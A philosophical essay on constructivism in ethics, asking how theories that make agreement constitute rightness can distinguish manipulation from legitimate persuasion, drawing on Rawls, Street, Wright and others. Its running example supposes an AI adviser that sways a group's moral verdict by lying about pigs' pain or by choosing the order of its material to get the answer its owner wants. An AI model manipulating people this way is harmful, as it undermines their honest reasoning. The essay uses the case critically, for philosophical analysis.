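# Telling manipulation from legitimate influence when agreement constitutes rightness

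## What does it mean for agreement to make something right?

Constructivism in ethics is the view that the outcome of a specified procedure of reflection or agreement, rather than any fact independent of that procedure, determines which moral claims are true. The American philosopher John Rawls brought the term into moral theory in lectures published in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), his concern was partly political. When both sides of a dispute claim to see an independent moral truth, each accuses the other of being blind to it, and the argument stalls. If what is right depends on what people would accept after reasoning together, nobody starts with privileged access to the answer.

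The idea is related to the older social contract theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, that tradition is distinctive because it derives justification from the agreement of the people concerned, without needing an outside truth to supply it.

But people who reason together also influence one another, and they are influenced by teachers, advertisers, politicians and now AI systems that can argue a case at any length. Some of this influence is part of good reflection, and some of it ruins reflection. So anyone who thinks that agreement makes acts right has to say which influences spoil an agreement. Asking the people who agreed isn't enough, because someone who had shaped their views thoroughly enough would also have shaped what they think of that influence.

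### Euthyphro's question

The distinction behind this problem goes back about 2,400 years to Plato's *Euthyphro* (available in English in the online collection Perseids). In the dialogue, a man is prosecuting his own father over a servant's death and is sure that this is the holy thing to do. Socrates presses him to define holiness, and he settles on whatever all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love holy things because they are holy, or whether those things are holy because the gods love them.

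Euthyphro does not follow, so Socrates turns to simpler cases. A thing is a carried thing because someone carries it, not the other way round. Likewise, a thing is beloved because someone loves it. Yet Euthyphro also grants that the gods love holy things because they are holy. If so, their holiness explains the love, and the love cannot be what makes them holy. Euthyphro has only named something that happens to holy things.

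The same choice comes up if we replace the gods with people and holiness with rightness. A moral realist gives Euthyphro's answer, that when people reflect well and agree that an act is wrong, they agree because it is wrong. On this view their agreement is at most evidence that the act is wrong. A constructivist gives the opposite answer, that their agreement is constitutive, which means that it makes the act right or wrong.

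Both kinds of agreement are familiar outside ethics. Suppose a hundred engineers agree that a bridge will hold forty tonnes. Their agreement is good evidence, but the bridge would hold the same weight if they had all said otherwise. If the town council votes for a weight limit of thirty tonnes, the vote makes thirty the limit, and a different vote would have set a different one. An inspector can test the bridge if someone bribes the engineers, but if someone bribes the council, there is no independent limit to check the vote against. The only way to challenge the result is to appeal to rules about what counts as a valid vote.

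Plato has Socrates remark, in passing, that the judges will listen to Euthyphro if they find him "a good speaker". A good speaker may mislead the judges if holiness does not depend on them, but if their verdict settled what was holy, a good enough speaker could make things holy by persuading them.

### Street's formula and Hussain's schema

*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) starts from the most widely used definition of constructivism, which comes from the philosopher Sharon Street. The definition applies to some set of normative judgements, meaning judgements about what people ought to do or have reason to do. A judgement in the set is correct if it would "withstand" a certain kind of scrutiny from the standpoint of further normative judgements. The theorist has to specify both the scrutiny and the standpoint.

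Greif traces part of this to Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice. If several people actually make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. Nobody can tell from the amounts alone whether the result was fair.

Nadeem Hussain, in *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism*, gives a more abstract version that makes the parts easier to see. Let *P* be a moral claim, *S* a class of subjects, *R* a procedure, *C* the conditions under which they follow it, and *O<sub>P</sub>* the outcome that corresponds to *P*. Then the constructivist's thesis is:

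> *P* is true if and only if *S* would produce *O<sub>P</sub>* by following *R* in *C*, and there is nothing more to the truth of *P* than this.

The last clause gives the constructivist's answer to Euthyphro's question, which is that something is right because ideal reasoners would agree on it. A realist could accept the first half, because a realist can hold that ideal reasoners would always arrive at the truth. But the realist denies that the truth consists in their arriving at it.

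Rawls's theory of justice fits the schema fairly well. *S* are free and equal citizens, *R* is the choice of principles for their society, and *C* is the "veil of ignorance", behind which no one knows their own talents, social position or deeper commitments. A principle of justice is sound because the citizens would choose it there. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon fills in the schema differently, holding that an act is wrong if it breaks rules of conduct that nobody seeking "informed, unforced, general agreement" could reasonably object to.

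Most of the problems that manipulation raises concern *C*. "Informed" and "unforced" are conditions that reflection has to meet before its outcome counts. Rawls has such a condition too, since he assumes throughout that the judgements in question rely on true information. Neither formula contains the word "unmanipulated", though it is hard to believe that either philosopher would accept an agreement produced by manipulation.

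Street later moved away from talk of procedures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains why with her baseball example. Street prefers to say that a runner is safe if the rules of baseball and what happened on the field entail it, rather than if a good umpire would call him safe, because even a good umpire might err. In ethics, the practical standpoint, meaning all of a person's values and evaluative judgements, takes the place of the rules. The definition then no longer depends on a fallible judge, although an outside influence can still change the values from which everything else follows.

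### Agreements that nobody has made

The agreement that matters is the one people reach, or would reach, after reflecting under the specified conditions. Few constructivists require people to have actually reached it. Hussain's schema uses "would" because, as he points out, there would be hardly any moral facts if the outcome had to occur in the real world, where hardly anyone has carried out the required procedure.

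The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to this move in *The Original Position* (1973). An actual contract binds people even when they misjudged their interests in signing it, but a hypothetical contract, he wrote, "is no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday I would have sold you my painting for $100 because I did not know its value, and on Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. No court should make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday. Or suppose that two poker players find in mid-hand that the deck is a card short, and one says that the other would surely have agreed beforehand to throw in such a hand. Dworkin thinks this appeal to hypothetical agreement only dramatises a different argument, that throwing the hand in is fair and sensible.

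Contract theorists can answer the painting example by saying that they use hypothetical agreement to model the reasons people have, and never meant it to bind anyone as a signature does. The poker example is harder for a constructivist, because if agreement merely draws attention to a fairness that was already there, it is only evidence of what is right. To avoid that conclusion, the constructivist has to hold that for some moral questions there is no fairness prior to the agreement.

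Manipulation is also a problem for views that appeal to hypothetical agreement. A theorist can stipulate that the imagined people reflect without being manipulated, but the stipulation is empty until someone says what counts as manipulation. And when real people deliberate, with or without an AI adviser, we have to ask whether their deliberation was close enough to the stipulated kind for its result to carry any weight.

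### How much the theorist takes as given

Rawls did not think that agreement makes all of morality. "We must have some material, as it were, from which to begin", he wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) quotes. His material included an ideal of the citizen, an ideal of social cooperation and the principles of practical reason. Scanlon likewise takes truths about reasons as given and constructs right and wrong from them. Philosophers call such views restricted constructivism. Thoroughgoing constructivists such as Street hold that all normative truths are constructed, including those about what anyone has reason to do.

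Street treats thoroughgoing constructivism as the limiting case of restricted constructivism. *Applications in Metaethics*, a 2013 Harvard course handout, disputes this, and the objection seems right. In restricted constructivism, a judgement has to withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of further judgements that are correct, and something other than the construction has to make them correct. Thoroughgoing constructivism changes the view a good deal by dropping the correctness requirement, so that a judgement has to withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's own other judgements, whatever they happen to be.

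It also changes what each theorist can do about manipulation. A restricted constructivist can include a norm against manipulation among the starting materials, but must then admit that at least one important moral claim is not made true by agreement. A thoroughgoing constructivist has no such materials. As Greif notes, Street cannot stipulate that kind values give people reasons and manipulative ones do not, because that rule would be a normative truth that nobody had constructed.

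Constructivists also disagree about what reflection draws on. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard hold that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to certain norms, because those norms are part of rational agency itself. On their view, proper reflection leads everyone to the same basic moral principles, whatever values they started with.

Humeans such as Street hold that a person's reasons follow from their own practical standpoint, so people with different values may have different reasons. They accept that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who cared above all about making others suffer, would have reason to torture.

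Pragmatists such as Cheryl Misak hold that a true belief is one that further argument and evidence would neither defeat nor improve on. Since people may not know when they have reached such a belief, pragmatists treat any current agreement as provisional.

### Persuasion, coercion and what lies between

In ordinary terms, rational persuasion is influence by reasons and evidence that the other person can assess, and coercion is influence by force or threats. Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces it with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. His reasons have failed to persuade her, and he is unwilling to threaten her. He might still make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people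 would call these tactics manipulative. Philosophers disagree about whether every influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion counts as manipulation. They also disagree about the definition. Some hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, others that it induces a mistake.

Manipulation need not involve falsehood. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The two statements carry the same information, and a surgeon who gives both still has to give one first. Some writers conclude that choosing the wording on purpose cannot be manipulative, because some wording is unavoidable. The encyclopedia replies with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just before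 it closes.

### One question, three histories

Suppose a hundred people spend several weeks reflecting, with the help of an AI adviser, on whether people may raise animals for food. Consider three possible histories of this process, each starting with the same people holding the same opinions.

In history A, the adviser begins with herding families and well-run small farms, dwells on them, and reaches the slaughterhouse late. At the end, 90 of the hundred say yes. In history B, it begins with the slaughterhouse and hens in crowded sheds and reaches the herders late, and 90 say no. Everything the adviser says in these two histories is true, and only the order, emphasis and examples differ. In history C, the adviser lies about an empirical fact by telling the group that pigs feel no pain, and 90 say yes.

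Here, 90 out of a hundred counts as agreement, although Scanlon's test requires much more than a large majority. The animals have no vote in any of the histories. This is a real problem for contract theories, but a separate one.

A moral realist who thinks the question has an answer can conclude that the group went wrong in at least one of A and B, because the two verdicts contradict each other and so one of them is false. The realist needs no theory of manipulation to conclude this, and no knowledge of what the adviser did. But the realist can't yet tell which verdict is false or whether anyone behaved badly, since an honest adviser can lead people to a false conclusion and a devious one can lead them to a true one. To decide who is to blame, the realist needs an account of manipulation, like everyone else.

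The constructivist can reject the result in history C because it fails Rawls's condition of true information. Whether pigs feel pain does not depend on what the hundred people agree about ethics, so the constructivist can check the adviser's statement against the facts about pigs.

A and B both meet that condition. If *C* requires only true information and plenty of time, the schema gives no single verdict, because the group would say yes if it heard the material in one order and no if it heard it in the other. The constructivist might conclude that each verdict is correct for the group that reached it, but then the adviser could make meat-eating right or wrong by rearranging its examples. Or the constructivist might count only verdicts that are the same in every order, in which case this question, and perhaps many others, has no answer.

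Otherwise they have to add to the entry conditions, so that at most one of the two histories qualifies. They can't add a ban on presentations that lead people away from the right answer, because there is no right answer until the reflection produces one. (The philosopher Crispin Wright requires more generally that the conditions for best judgement presuppose no facts which those judgements are meant to fix.) They need some other description of what was wrong with the order or the emphasis, and that is a theory of which influences are legitimate.

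Street does have a rule about order, for a related problem within a single mind. In Greif's example, Joe values both his long-term health and smoking. If he starts from health, he concludes that he should give up smoking; if he starts from smoking, he concludes that he need not live so long. Street says he should start from the values he holds most strongly, because those are more truly his. Greif objects that someone who starts from a weaker value is still valuing, if badly, so the rule cannot come from the idea of valuing alone. A similar objection appears in the Harvard handout. The rule also would not help with the hundred people if the adviser's emphasis changed how strongly they held their values. A person may well care more about animals after weeks that began in the slaughterhouse, and the same person may care more about a way of life after weeks that began with the herders. Starting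 from the strongest value would then give yes in history A and no in history B.

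## Why can agreement not decide for itself which influences count as manipulation?

A constructivist who wants to throw out history A or history B needs a theory of legitimate influence. If people's reflective agreement can settle whether anyone may raise animals for food, perhaps it can also settle how people may influence one another. The hundred people could take up that question next.

This does not work, and a numbered argument makes it easier to see why.

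1. If someone manipulates people into agreeing that an act is right, their agreement does not make it right.
2. So the entry conditions for reflection have to exclude manipulation.
3. They exclude nothing in particular until the word "manipulation" has a meaning.
4. The meaning could come from the agreement itself, from a moral term such as "wrongful influence", from the idea of whatever misleads people, or from non-moral facts about how an influence works.
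5. The agreement cannot supply it, because incompatible standards can each win the approval of the people who reflect under them.
6. A moral term makes the account circular, since the agreement was going to tell us what is wrong.
7. "Whatever misleads people" makes the account empty, because it rules out error without identifying any influence.
8. That leaves non-moral facts, and then someone has to say why those facts should disqualify an agreement.

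If the argument is sound, constructivists need a non-procedural standard, which is a test of manipulation whose content does not depend on the agreement it protects.

Constructivists could escape by rejecting step 1, but then they would have to accept a verdict in favour of factory farming even if a drug in the water supply had caused it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* quotes Simon Blackburn on a similar case. If everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, he writes, that would not make it permissible: "it just means that everybody has deteriorated". Most constructivists would want to say the same about the drug, and to do so they need a way to tell deterioration from an honest change of mind.

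### Two standards that approve themselves

A toy model illustrates the problem with letting agreement set its own standard. Let the standard *S* be a list of the influences that people may use on each other while they reflect. (In Hussain's schema, *S* stood for a group of people.) Let *f(S)* be the standard that people would endorse after reflecting under the influences that *S* permits. If *f(S)* = *S*, the agreement is self-certifying, meaning that it approves the influences that produced it.

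Suppose that *S*<sub>1</sub> lets the AI adviser choose the order and emphasis of its material for effect, while *S*<sub>2</sub> makes it present everything in random order. The hundred people now discuss which rule is better. Under *S*<sub>1</sub>, the adviser opens with a gifted teacher whose careful ordering helped a class understand evolution, stays with that example for an hour, and mentions advertising just before lunch. The people conclude that arranging material for effect is a normal part of explaining things. Under *S*<sub>2</sub>, they hear the same examples shuffled. Several of them notice their opinions lurching with whatever they heard last, and the group concludes that nobody should control the order. So:

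> *f(S*<sub>1</sub>*)* = *S*<sub>1</sub> and *f(S*<sub>2</sub>*)* = *S*<sub>2</sub>

A constructivist who says "use whatever standard people would endorse on reflection" now has two answers and no way to choose between them. The choice matters because under *S*<sub>1</sub> the adviser can produce either history A or history B at will.

Real people might not behave like this. With only two standards, *f* can take four forms. In one, people endorse whichever standard they reflected under, as here. In another, they endorse the opposite one. In the remaining two, they endorse the same standard whichever one they reflected under, so agreement selects that standard. I think a constructivist could reasonably find that possibility reassuring. If people who heard everything in random order still concluded that advisers may arrange their material, that would count in the advisers' favour.

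But an adviser that is persuasive enough can get people to approve of its methods whenever it is allowed to use them, which guarantees *f(S*<sub>1</sub>*)* = *S*<sub>1</sub>. The strict standard can then at best tie with the permissive one.

Could some further rule break the tie? We might always prefer the stricter standard, except that the strictest standard of all forbids teaching. We might start from the standards that people hold today and apply *f* over and over until the result stops changing. Then the result depends on today's standards, which earlier teachers, advertisers and politicians helped to form. Or we might let the hundred people pick the tie-breaking rule, but they would have to think about it under *S*<sub>1</sub> or under *S*<sub>2</sub>. Some of these rules may be sensible, but the agreement does not provide the case for any of them. (Pragmatists reply that people can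 revise their standards from within inquiry.)

In *Truth in Ethics*, Crispin Wright (1995) accepts a similar predicament. He suggests that a moral claim is true if people can justify it at some stage and it then stays justified however much they add to or improve their thinking. He grants that people can judge what counts as an improvement only from within a moral outlook, by "the exercise of those very sensibilities" that are developing. In the toy model, people under *S*<sub>1</sub> would regard a move to *S*<sub>2</sub> as a loss, and vice versa.

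Wright is not alarmed by the possibility that moral thinking is irreducibly local. If it is, he sees little consolation in believing in moral facts that some cultures, perhaps including ours, are bound to miss. This seems a fair reply to realists, since a realist who has spent weeks under *S*<sub>1</sub> is no better placed to notice the problem. But Wright is thinking of cultures that drifted apart without anyone planning it. In the toy model, someone can decide in advance where a group will settle, which is more worrying than the possibility that other groups settle elsewhere.

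### Wright's equation

The objections to moral terms and to "whatever misleads" become exact with a tool that Wright developed for comparing colours with shapes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, he wanted to know when people's best judgements determine the facts in some area and when they merely track facts that hold anyway. For wrongness, his "provisional equation" would be:

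> *C* → (*x* is wrong ↔ *J* judges that *x* is wrong)

In words, if conditions *C* hold, then *x* is wrong exactly when *J*, the person judging, judges that it is. As with the "if and only if" in Hussain's schema, a realist can accept this too. Wright holds that *J*'s judgements determine the facts only if the equation meets four conditions:

- **A priority.** Anyone who has the concept can know that the equation is true just by thinking about the concept.
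- **Substantiality.** *C* describes definite circumstances and does not amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right".
- **Independence.** *C* presupposes no facts of the kind that *J*'s judgements are to determine.
- **The extremal condition.** There is no better explanation of why the equation meets the other conditions than that *J*'s judgements determine the facts.

Colour passes this test. To judge whether a thing is red, an attentive person with normal eyesight needs to see it fairly close up and in good light, such as outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. We can check that these conditions hold without knowing what colour the thing is. The person needs the concept of red, but having it does not settle the colour of any particular object.

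Pain shows why Wright needs the extremal condition. People are rarely wrong about whether they are in pain, so an equation for pain seems to meet the other three conditions. But their judgments are reliable because they feel the pain, not because judging that they are in pain makes it true.

Shape does worse. People have to look at an object from several positions to judge its shape, and the shape must not change between one look and the next. If we add to *C* that the shape stays the same, we presuppose that it has a shape before anyone has judged it, which breaks independence. Wright suggests a way round this, which is to have several people look from different positions at the same moment. (He thinks shape fails anyway. Rulers overrule eyes, and only experience can tell us that the two usually agree.)

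His suggestion can be applied to the AI adviser. We could divide the hundred people into ten groups, give each group the material in a different order, and accept a verdict only if all ten reach it. This test is attractive because it would catch histories A and B without anyone having to know beforehand whether raising animals for food is wrong. But somebody has to decide which variations a verdict must survive. If only the order varies, an adviser can still sway people through its tone or its choice of examples. If the variations include lies and hypnosis, hardly any verdict will survive. So we need a list of the influences that ought to make no difference, and we can't draw it up without already having a view about which influences are legitimate.

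### The chameleon on the green carpet

Wright puts *C* at the front of his equation because of a problem the philosopher Mark Johnston raised. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. Someone has to turn on the light to judge its colour properly, but in the light the chameleon turns green. If "red" meant "such that people would judge it red in good light", the chameleon in the dark would not be red, although it is. With *C* at the front, the equation covers only cases in which the light is actually on, so it implies nothing about the chameleon in the dark.

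Constructivism as Hussain states it has the form that Wright gave up. It concerns what people *would* conclude if they followed the procedure, and weeks of reflection can change people much as the light changes the chameleon. This does no harm when the question is about something that reflection doesn't affect, such as whether pigs feel pain. It is more serious for Humeans, who derive a person's reasons from that person's values. After three weeks with the adviser, a farmer may value different things than she did before. She may say that she has discovered what she cared about all along, but she might well say this whether the adviser had revealed her values or replaced them.

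Wright's repair creates a dilemma for the constructivist. If the equation covers only people who have completed the reflection, it leaves nearly every moral question open because, as Hussain pointed out, hardly anyone has completed it. If it also covers other people, the constructivist has to say which changes during reflection reveal what was already there, like turning on the light, and which alter it, like recolouring the chameleon.

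### Jones's remark and wrongful influence

Wright tried his equation on morality in a 1988 paper. His example is the judgement that Jones's remark was "culpably insensitive". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions he thought a judge must meet. The judge must consider Jones's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no mistake of logic or non-moral fact, take in everything morally relevant, pay full attention, and have no doubt about having done all this. The judge must also be morally suitable, which Wright explains as having "the right moral principles", or the right intuitions or sentiments, "or whatever".

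Requiring judges to be morally suitable violates the equation's independence condition, because we can't say who has the right principles without relying on moral facts of the kind that the judgements were going to determine. It also violates substantiality, because it is hard to see how a judge with all the right principles and sentiments could get the answer wrong. The phrase "everything morally relevant" looks suspicious for the same reason. Wright concludes that whether someone is in a position to make a sound moral judgement is itself partly a moral question, and that comparing moral qualities to colours is a mistake.

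Few constructivists would openly require a judge with the right principles. Requiring an "unmanipulated" judge sounds much more neutral, but whether it is depends on how manipulation is defined. A moralised definition already contains a moral term, and might simply define manipulation as wrongful influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this option but says it has not been popular among philosophers.

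A constructivist could not use the equation to decide whether an influence was wrong. Let *i* be the adviser's choice of order in history A, and let *J* be one of the hundred people. *C* now includes the condition that nobody has influenced *J* wrongfully, and *i* is one of the influences on *J*, so *C* holds only if *i* was not wrong. Whenever the equation applies, then, it is already settled that *i* was not wrong. Worse, only verdicts that acquit the adviser can count, because if *J* complains that *i* was wrong, the equation implies that *C* did not hold.

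We could ask a second group, which never met the adviser, to judge whether *i* was wrong. But other people have influenced the second group, and someone would have to check that those influences were not wrong. A third group could do this, but it would need checking too. The checking either goes on forever, comes back to a group whose own verdict is in question, or stops with a group that we trust on other grounds.

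Even someone who does not mind the circle has reason to avoid this definition, because whether an influence was wrong is a different question from whether it spoils an agreement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving, an FBI interrogator, manipulates Tonya, a captured terrorist, into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Many people think that he does nothing wrong on balance. Now suppose that the same treatment also leaves Tonya agreeing that bombings are wrong. Her new opinion may well be true, but agreement produced this way is a poor basis for making it true, and a rule that excluded only wrongful influence would still count it. Conversely, an adviser might break a confidence to show the group an accurate report on slaughterhouses. That may be wrong, but the report is true and relevant, and it is hard to see how reading it spoils the group's reflection.

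### Whatever misleads people

We could also avoid listing particular influences by defining manipulation as whatever leads people away from the right answer. Wright's substantiality condition is meant to exclude this kind of phrase, and a lecture he gave in 1987 helps explain why.

Wright, in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, considers the claim that something is red if and only if normal observers would see it as red in normal circumstances. If "normal" means statistically usual, our responses in the usual circumstances can make things red. If "normal" means free of anything that interferes with detecting red, the redness is there already, and the claim holds because we have excluded every situation in which people fail to detect it.

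"Nothing has misled them" works like "nothing interferes with detection". Suppose that Anna has an opinion on whether the number of birds now in Norway is even, and that nothing has led her to a false opinion. Then her opinion is true, but it doesn't make the number even or odd. If *C* means that nothing has misled *J* about *x*, the resulting equation holds for wrongness in the same trivial way, and a realist can readily accept it. It also doesn't help with the hundred people, since it doesn't settle whether to start with the herders or the slaughterhouse.

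On the statistical reading, people count as unmanipulated if others have influenced them only in the usual ways. This reading is more useful because it is definite enough, and we could find out which influences are usual without making moral judgements. But advertising is usual, so it would not count as manipulation, and neither would an AI adviser's methods once everyone has an AI adviser.

Wright answers the corresponding worry about colour by saying that if everyone went colour-blind tomorrow, colours need not change, because the judgements that count are those of observers who are normal as things actually are. A constructivist could likewise fix the list of usual influences as it stands today, so that no future adviser could make its methods legitimate by spreading them. I think this helps, but it also means that any influence now on the list would stay legitimate permanently. Under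 the same rule, a list drawn up in 1850 would have made that period's ordinary methods of persuasion permanently legitimate.

### Wood's advice

How common an influence is, then, seems to be the wrong non-moral fact to use in defining manipulation. A better definition might depend on whether people can notice the influence, or whether it works by giving them false beliefs. The philosopher Allen Wood argues for definitions of this general kind. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that moral argument should proceed by "identifying objective facts about a situation" that give us good reasons to condemn or approve of something. A definition that already includes the condemnation, like "murder" defined as wrongful homicide, gets in the way of that.

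The encyclopedia adds that Wood's criticism applies only to definitions that contain a complete moral verdict. One can still define manipulation by a feature, such as deception, that people have separate grounds for thinking bad.

This is good advice, and it gives the constructivist an entry condition that passes two of Wright's tests. Suppose manipulation means ordering the material to bring about a particular verdict. An auditor could look for it in the adviser's records without having any opinion about animals, so the condition passes the independence test. It also passes the substantiality test, because people who weren't manipulated in this way could still reason badly.

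But why should that fact spoil an agreement? A physics teacher also orders her lessons so that her students will end up believing a particular thing, and nobody thinks this spoils their belief. Perhaps the difference is that physics has right answers independent of what the class thinks, but then a constructivist cannot appeal to that difference. Perhaps the difference is the teacher's reasons for choosing the order, or what the students could find out if they asked. Whatever the answer is, the definition does not supply it. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about morally neutral definitions in general, which do not explain why the wrongful cases of manipulation are wrong.

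Wood can answer by pointing to the reasons that the facts give us, because nothing in his argument requires agreement to create those reasons. Thoroughgoing constructivists can't stop there. If they say that people would agree on reflection that choosing the order for effect spoils a verdict, we have to ask under which influences they would agree to it. People who reflect under *S*<sub>2</sub> think so, and people who reflect under *S*<sub>1</sub> do not. (David Enoch has a broader objection, which is that people who deny any independent truth have no good reason to care about ideal conditions in the first place.)

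### Shafer-Landau's dilemma

In 2003, the moral realist Russ Shafer-Landau published a similar argument against constructivism as a whole. Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2023), defends Humean constructivism and presents that argument as a choice about the starting conditions.

If the starting conditions include moral constraints, those constraints were not products of the construction, and Shafer-Landau thinks the view is then a form of moral realism. If they include none, we have no reason to expect the results to match our most settled moral convictions. The procedure might approve of racial segregation, for example. To give up our convictions in favour of its results, we would need to trust the procedure more than the convictions, and he thinks that highly unlikely. Mark Timmons has raised a similar dilemma against constructivists.

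Mitchell chooses to do without moral constraints. He argues that a theory can gain some credibility in ways other than matching our convictions, such as explaining why moral judgements motivate people or avoiding mysterious moral properties. He also points out that, for a constructivist, a settled conviction is just an attitude of valuing that very many people hold with great confidence.

I find this a reasonable answer to Shafer-Landau, who objects to the procedure's results. A constructivist can accept some surprising results if the theory is attractive enough in other respects. Manipulation raises a different difficulty, because unless something in the starting conditions separates history A from history B, there is no single result to accept. Mitchell's description of settled convictions adds to the worry. He describes them as attitudes that very many people hold with great confidence,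 and a successful campaign of persuasion produces such attitudes.

### Can restricted constructivism stop the regress?

Restricted constructivists can instead include a rule about manipulation among their starting assumptions. According to Greif, Street objects that such theories assume reasons that nobody constructed and leave others to explain them. That is true, but it doesn't seem to be enough to reject these theories, since Rawls never claimed to construct everything, and a theory that explains most of justice from a few assumptions still explains a good deal.

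Restricting what agreement determines also helps with Wright's independence condition. If agreement determines whether people may raise animals for food, but not which influences spoil an agreement, then *C* can mention manipulation without being circular.

Restricted constructivists have to be careful, though, about which claims they construct and which they assume. Scanlon's theory presumably explains the wrongness of manipulation as it explains every other wrong, so that wrongness is constructed, but they have to assume that manipulation spoils agreement. This is consistent because, as the case of Irving and the bomb showed, the two claims are separate.

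A harder problem is that whether something counts as manipulation can depend on the question under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes making Tonya feel guilty in its list of tactics, but allows that this may not be manipulative if what she prefers to do is seriously immoral. Suppose the adviser makes the hundred people feel guilty about eating bacon. If eating bacon is seriously wrong, the adviser has helped them feel what they ought to feel, but otherwise the adviser has used guilt to manipulate them. We would have to know whether eating bacon is wrong to know whether the group's verdict on it counts, so independence fails again.

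Restricted constructivists can avoid this only by defining manipulation without mentioning whether the resulting feelings are appropriate. For example, they might forbid an adviser to use guilt at all, or allow it only in ways that people can see and question. Either rule will sometimes exclude an influence that improved someone's moral understanding. I think restricted constructivism is still the best of these replies, because its defenders say openly that something other than agreement settles which agreements count. Like everyone else, they must then explain what manipulation is and why it matters.

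### Presuming that nobody was manipulated

Wright's work suggests a way to postpone that task. He thinks a person's judgements about her own intentions help determine what she intends, provided she has the right concepts and is paying attention. But people sometimes deceive themselves about their intentions. Wright can't just add "and she is not deceiving herself" to *C*. He uses "self-deception" for any motivated state that might lead to ignorance or error about one's intentions, so the addition would rule out mistakes by definition.

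Khani's *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception* examines Wright's solution in detail. Wright takes the condition out of *C* and makes it a presumption. We may assume that a person is not deceiving herself unless we have "determinate evidence to the contrary". Her judgement then settles what she intends unless such evidence turns up. This means the equation is no longer strictly knowable a priori, though Wright thinks it is still reasonable a priori to believe it.

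A constructivist could treat manipulation the same way, letting people's agreement stand unless there is evidence that somebody manipulated them. We ordinarily treat one another's opinions much like this, and doing so does not require a complete list of manipulative influences in advance.

The two cases differ, however, in what would count as evidence. Khani imagines someone who says she intends to go to the cinema. If she walks to the shopping mall instead, or is holding a ticket for the zoo, other people can see that her words and conduct don't match. Manipulation need not produce such a mismatch. The people in history A say that raising animals for food is fine and keep buying bacon, while the people in history B say it is wrong and stop. Observers would see that both groups act consistently with what they say. To find evidence of manipulation, we would have to look at how they came by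 their opinions, and we would already need to know what counts as manipulation.

It is also unclear whether evidence of manipulation matters in itself or only as a sign that manipulation occurred. Wright holds that when a person's view of her own intention fits well enough with her behaviour and the rest of what she thinks, nothing further makes it true that she has the intention. If the same went for agreement, any agreement with no trace of manipulation would be legitimate, and an adviser could make its verdicts right by hiding its methods better. To avoid that, the constructivist has to say that hidden manipulation invalidates an agreement even when nobody ever finds out. But then the evidence only reveals what is wrong with the agreement, and the constructivist still has to explain what manipulation is.

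Wright's presumption also depends on other people. Someone who deceives herself is badly placed to notice it, and Khani points out that if she lived alone in an abandoned city, she would have no reliable way of finding out. Other people can help the hundred notice that they have been misled only if the adviser hasn't influenced those people too. If everyone consults the same adviser, or several that work alike, there may be no such people. Wright's requirement that a judge be free of doubt about whether the conditions hold is no safeguard either, because good manipulators leave people free of doubt.

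Khani thinks Wright need not have worried about self-deception. If a person deceived herself about nearly everything, she would not be a rational agent, and the theory assumes that she is one. If she deceives herself only now and then, the lapses matter no more to the theory than slips of the tongue do. Neither argument applies to manipulation. A whole population could have manipulated values and still be coherent and rational. And if the group's agreement makes things right, one undetected manipulation on one question is enough to change what is right.

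Does the presumption survive influence that is both widespread and hard to detect? Some invented numbers help here. Let *p* be the share of agreements that involve manipulation, and let *d* be the chance of finding evidence when there has been some. Assume that there are no false alarms. If we look and find nothing, the probability that there was manipulation anyway is:

> *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

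If manipulation affects 2% of agreements and investigators catch it 90% of the time, an agreement in which they find none has about a 0.2% chance of having been manipulated, so it is reasonable to presume that it wasn't. If manipulation affects 60% of agreements and investigators catch it 10% of the time, finding none only lowers the chance from 60% to about 57%, and it would be more sensible to presume that the agreement was manipulated.

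Wright could object that his presumption never rested on frequencies. He thinks it belongs to the "grammar" of talk about intentions, meaning that treating people as authorities on what they intend is part of ascribing intentions to them at all. But the idea of agreement doesn't imply that the people who agree haven't been manipulated. We understand what it would be for most of a country to agree on something because somebody had manipulated them.

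So the presumption can be a sensible working rule where manipulation is rare and leaves traces, but only for people who already know what would count as a trace. Suppose we find records showing that the adviser tried both orders on small trial groups and then used the one that gave the answer its owner wanted. Most of us would say that this defeats the presumption, but anyone who says so already believes that choosing an order for that reason spoils a verdict. The hundred people, if they reflected under *S*<sub>1</sub>, may read the same records and see nothing wrong.

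## Is manipulation influence that bypasses reason?

An auditor who checks the adviser's records for manipulation needs to know what to look for. Many philosophers have suggested the bypassing account, on which manipulation works by avoiding the target's rational deliberation.

Constructivists have good reason to like this idea because it seems to describe a psychological process without using a moral term. It also seems able to explain why manipulation spoils an agreement, which the rule against ordering material for effect did not. If an act is right because people would agree on it after reflecting, then a conclusion they reached without reflecting is not the kind of agreement the theory is about.

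Jongepier and Klenk's *Online manipulation* (2022) calls accounts like this "process views" because these accounts define manipulation by how an influence works. Outcome views define it by what happens to the target, such as harm or a loss of autonomy. An outcome view would raise the same problem for a constructivist as defining manipulation as whatever misleads people.

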